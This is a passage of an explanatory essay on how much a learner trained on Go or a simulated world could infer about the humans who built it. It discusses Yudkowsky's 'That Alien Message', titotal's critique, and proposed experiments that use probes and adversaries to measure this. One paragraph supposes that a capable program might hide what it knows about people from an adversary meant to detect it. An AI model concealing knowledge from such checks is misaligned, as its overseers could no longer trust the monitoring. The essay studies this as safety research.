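| Collection of text | 10 trillion characters, compressed to 1 bit each | 10 trillion bits | Beliefs, plans, arguments, jokes, lies and much else |

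The limit for the text is more than a billion times the limit for Go, but a source may contain much less about human minds than its limit allows. The physics engine's code, for example, is 4,000 times as long as the rules of Go, but nearly all of it concerns forces and collisions, so a single page of a diary could contain more about human minds than the code does.

The code for Go, too, must contain far less than 8,000 bits of information about people, because almost all of its length defines the game. A rule is evidence about its makers only if different makers would probably have chosen differently. By comparison, 8,000 bits used to describe people would be enough for a paragraph of about 170 words, which could explain that they form families, fear death and sometimes lie.

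Suppose a learner wants to know whether the inventors of Go were patient, and considers both answers equally likely. Suppose also that patient inventors would choose a large board 60% of the time and impatient ones 40% of the time. Seeing a large board raises the probability that they were patient from 50% to only 60%. On average, learning the size of the board provides

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

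about their patience. Even this small gain requires the learner to know how patience affects the choice of a board, which the rules of Go don't explain.

### How much could a powerful learner infer?

A limit of a few thousand bits may not be reassuring if a very intelligent system could learn a lot from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Garrabrant works, made the best-known argument of this kind in *That Alien Message* (2008). He imagines a civilisation much cleverer than ours that notices stars flickering in a pattern, at one bit per second. After almost seven weeks it has received a picture of about 4.2 million bits. Over the following decades, with a few more pictures, its scientists work out the physics of the universe the pictures came from.

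Yudkowsky used the story to argue that people learn far less from their observations than is theoretically possible. In principle, each new bit can be expected to rule out up to half of the remaining probability, so 8,000 bits could single out one possibility from 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. He claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

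In a detailed criticism published in 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from the first few frames, perhaps including that space has three dimensions and that objects accelerate as they fall. Each later frame would add less because it would mostly repeat the earlier ones. Many theories would still fit the frames. For example, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The theory that masses attract each other would look less plausible than these alternatives because it would require an enormous unseen mass below the picture.

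Observing more apples wouldn't settle the matter. The attraction between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, physicists had to build equipment that excluded such disturbances. titotal concludes that even a perfect reasoner needs observations suited to the question.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it first appears. Yudkowsky said the reasoner would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, while titotal mainly disputes that it would have good grounds to believe the theory. Yudkowsky also accepted that a bit provides no information about anything it isn't correlated with. titotal's criticism is persuasive about what a reasoner could know, as opposed to what it could imagine.

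From the rules of Go, an ideal reasoner might well list "evolved creatures who enjoy contests" among the possible makers. But the rules would also fit makers with quite different minds, or with no minds, since the program Ludi has invented playable games. To choose between these explanations, the reasoner would need evidence that varies with the kind of maker, and the rules provide very little.

Even in Yudkowsky's story, the scientists begin to work out the aliens' psychology much later, and not from the physics but from pictures of creatures moving objects with their tentacles and trying to teach a word. The lesson is slow and simple, which suggests that the aliens have underestimated their audience. The pictures are evidence about minds because they show minds at work, which the rules of Go do not.

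titotal makes a further point that applies to every simulated environment. The apple and the grass in the article's pictures were computer-generated, and the programs that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that studied the pictures could at best have discovered how the programs worked. In the same way, a learner in a simulator can discover only what its builders put there, including things they put there by accident.

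Present systems are also very far from ideal reasoners. AlphaZero adjusts a network to predict search results and winners. It doesn't consider which possible universes would contain its rules. Its training therefore probably extracts much less of the information present than Yudkowsky's reasoner would. Christiano's objection has force because it is uncertain how long this will remain true of more general systems.

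### How could anyone measure the leak?

To measure how much a Go program knows about people, a researcher would ideally train it in many worlds where different kinds of people had invented different games, then compare the trained networks. This experiment is impossible because there is only one human history.

A comment on Christiano's post describes an alternative in which a second program, the adversary, tries to extract facts about people from the first program's internal calculations. Developers could then train the first program so that the adversary fails. But the adversary may learn the facts about people itself, in which case its success shows nothing about the first program. Giving the adversary less time or computing power would make this less likely, but a capable first program might then hide these facts well enough that the adversary couldn't extract them.

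Garrabrant also thought ordinary mutual information was not quite the right measure. A physics program and a physicist both contain information about physics, so their mutual information is high even if the program contains nothing about physicists. A better measure would subtract the information both could have gotten from physics itself. He suspected that researchers had not yet invented the concept they needed.

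AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game in training, yet it predicted professionals' moves nearly as well as a network trained on such games. This was probably because it had learned to find good moves, and professionals often play good moves. Overall accuracy at predicting human moves could therefore be a misleading test of whether a system has a model of human players. Evidence of such a model would have to come from the moves where people differ from strong play, such as their typical mistakes.

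Researchers could avoid the problem of a single history by using artificial people. They could build many copies of a simple world and fill half of them with scripted characters that are cautious and half with characters that are bold. The characters would build houses, put up fences and store food for a while, and then disappear. Researchers could then run three tests on the worlds they left behind:

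1. Train a classifier on the complete record of each world, to see how much information about the characters is present.
2. Reward a learner for identifying the characters from its own exploration, to see how much it can extract.
3. Train another learner on an unrelated task, such as collecting stones, and then use a probe to see how much it has picked up without being rewarded for it.

A probe is a small network trained to read a particular fact from another network's internal numbers. OpenAI's researchers used one to show that their robot hand had learned to estimate the size of its cube. Here, the researchers would fit the probe on learners from some worlds and test it on learners from others. If it correctly identified the characters 75% of the time, the learners must contain at least

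1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

out of the 1 bit needed to identify them with certainty. The researchers would also have to run the probe on untrained networks placed in the same worlds. If it did equally well there, the information would be coming from what the networks were seeing at the time, and not from anything they had learned.

A successful probe would show that the information was there, but not that the learner used it. To help find out whether it did, researchers could test the trained learner's behaviour on a new task in which knowledge of the characters was useful, such as bargaining with them, and compare it with a learner trained in a world the characters had never affected. If the first learner picked up bargaining faster, it had probably acquired something useful about the characters. If there was no difference, it might still have knowledge that this task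 did not bring out.

An experiment like this could show how the leak changes as learners become more capable, and whether rewarding an unrelated task is enough to keep it small. That would be some evidence on Christiano's main worry, that facts hidden from today's systems may not stay hidden from better ones. The experiment could not measure the size of the real leak, because scripted characters are far simpler than people.
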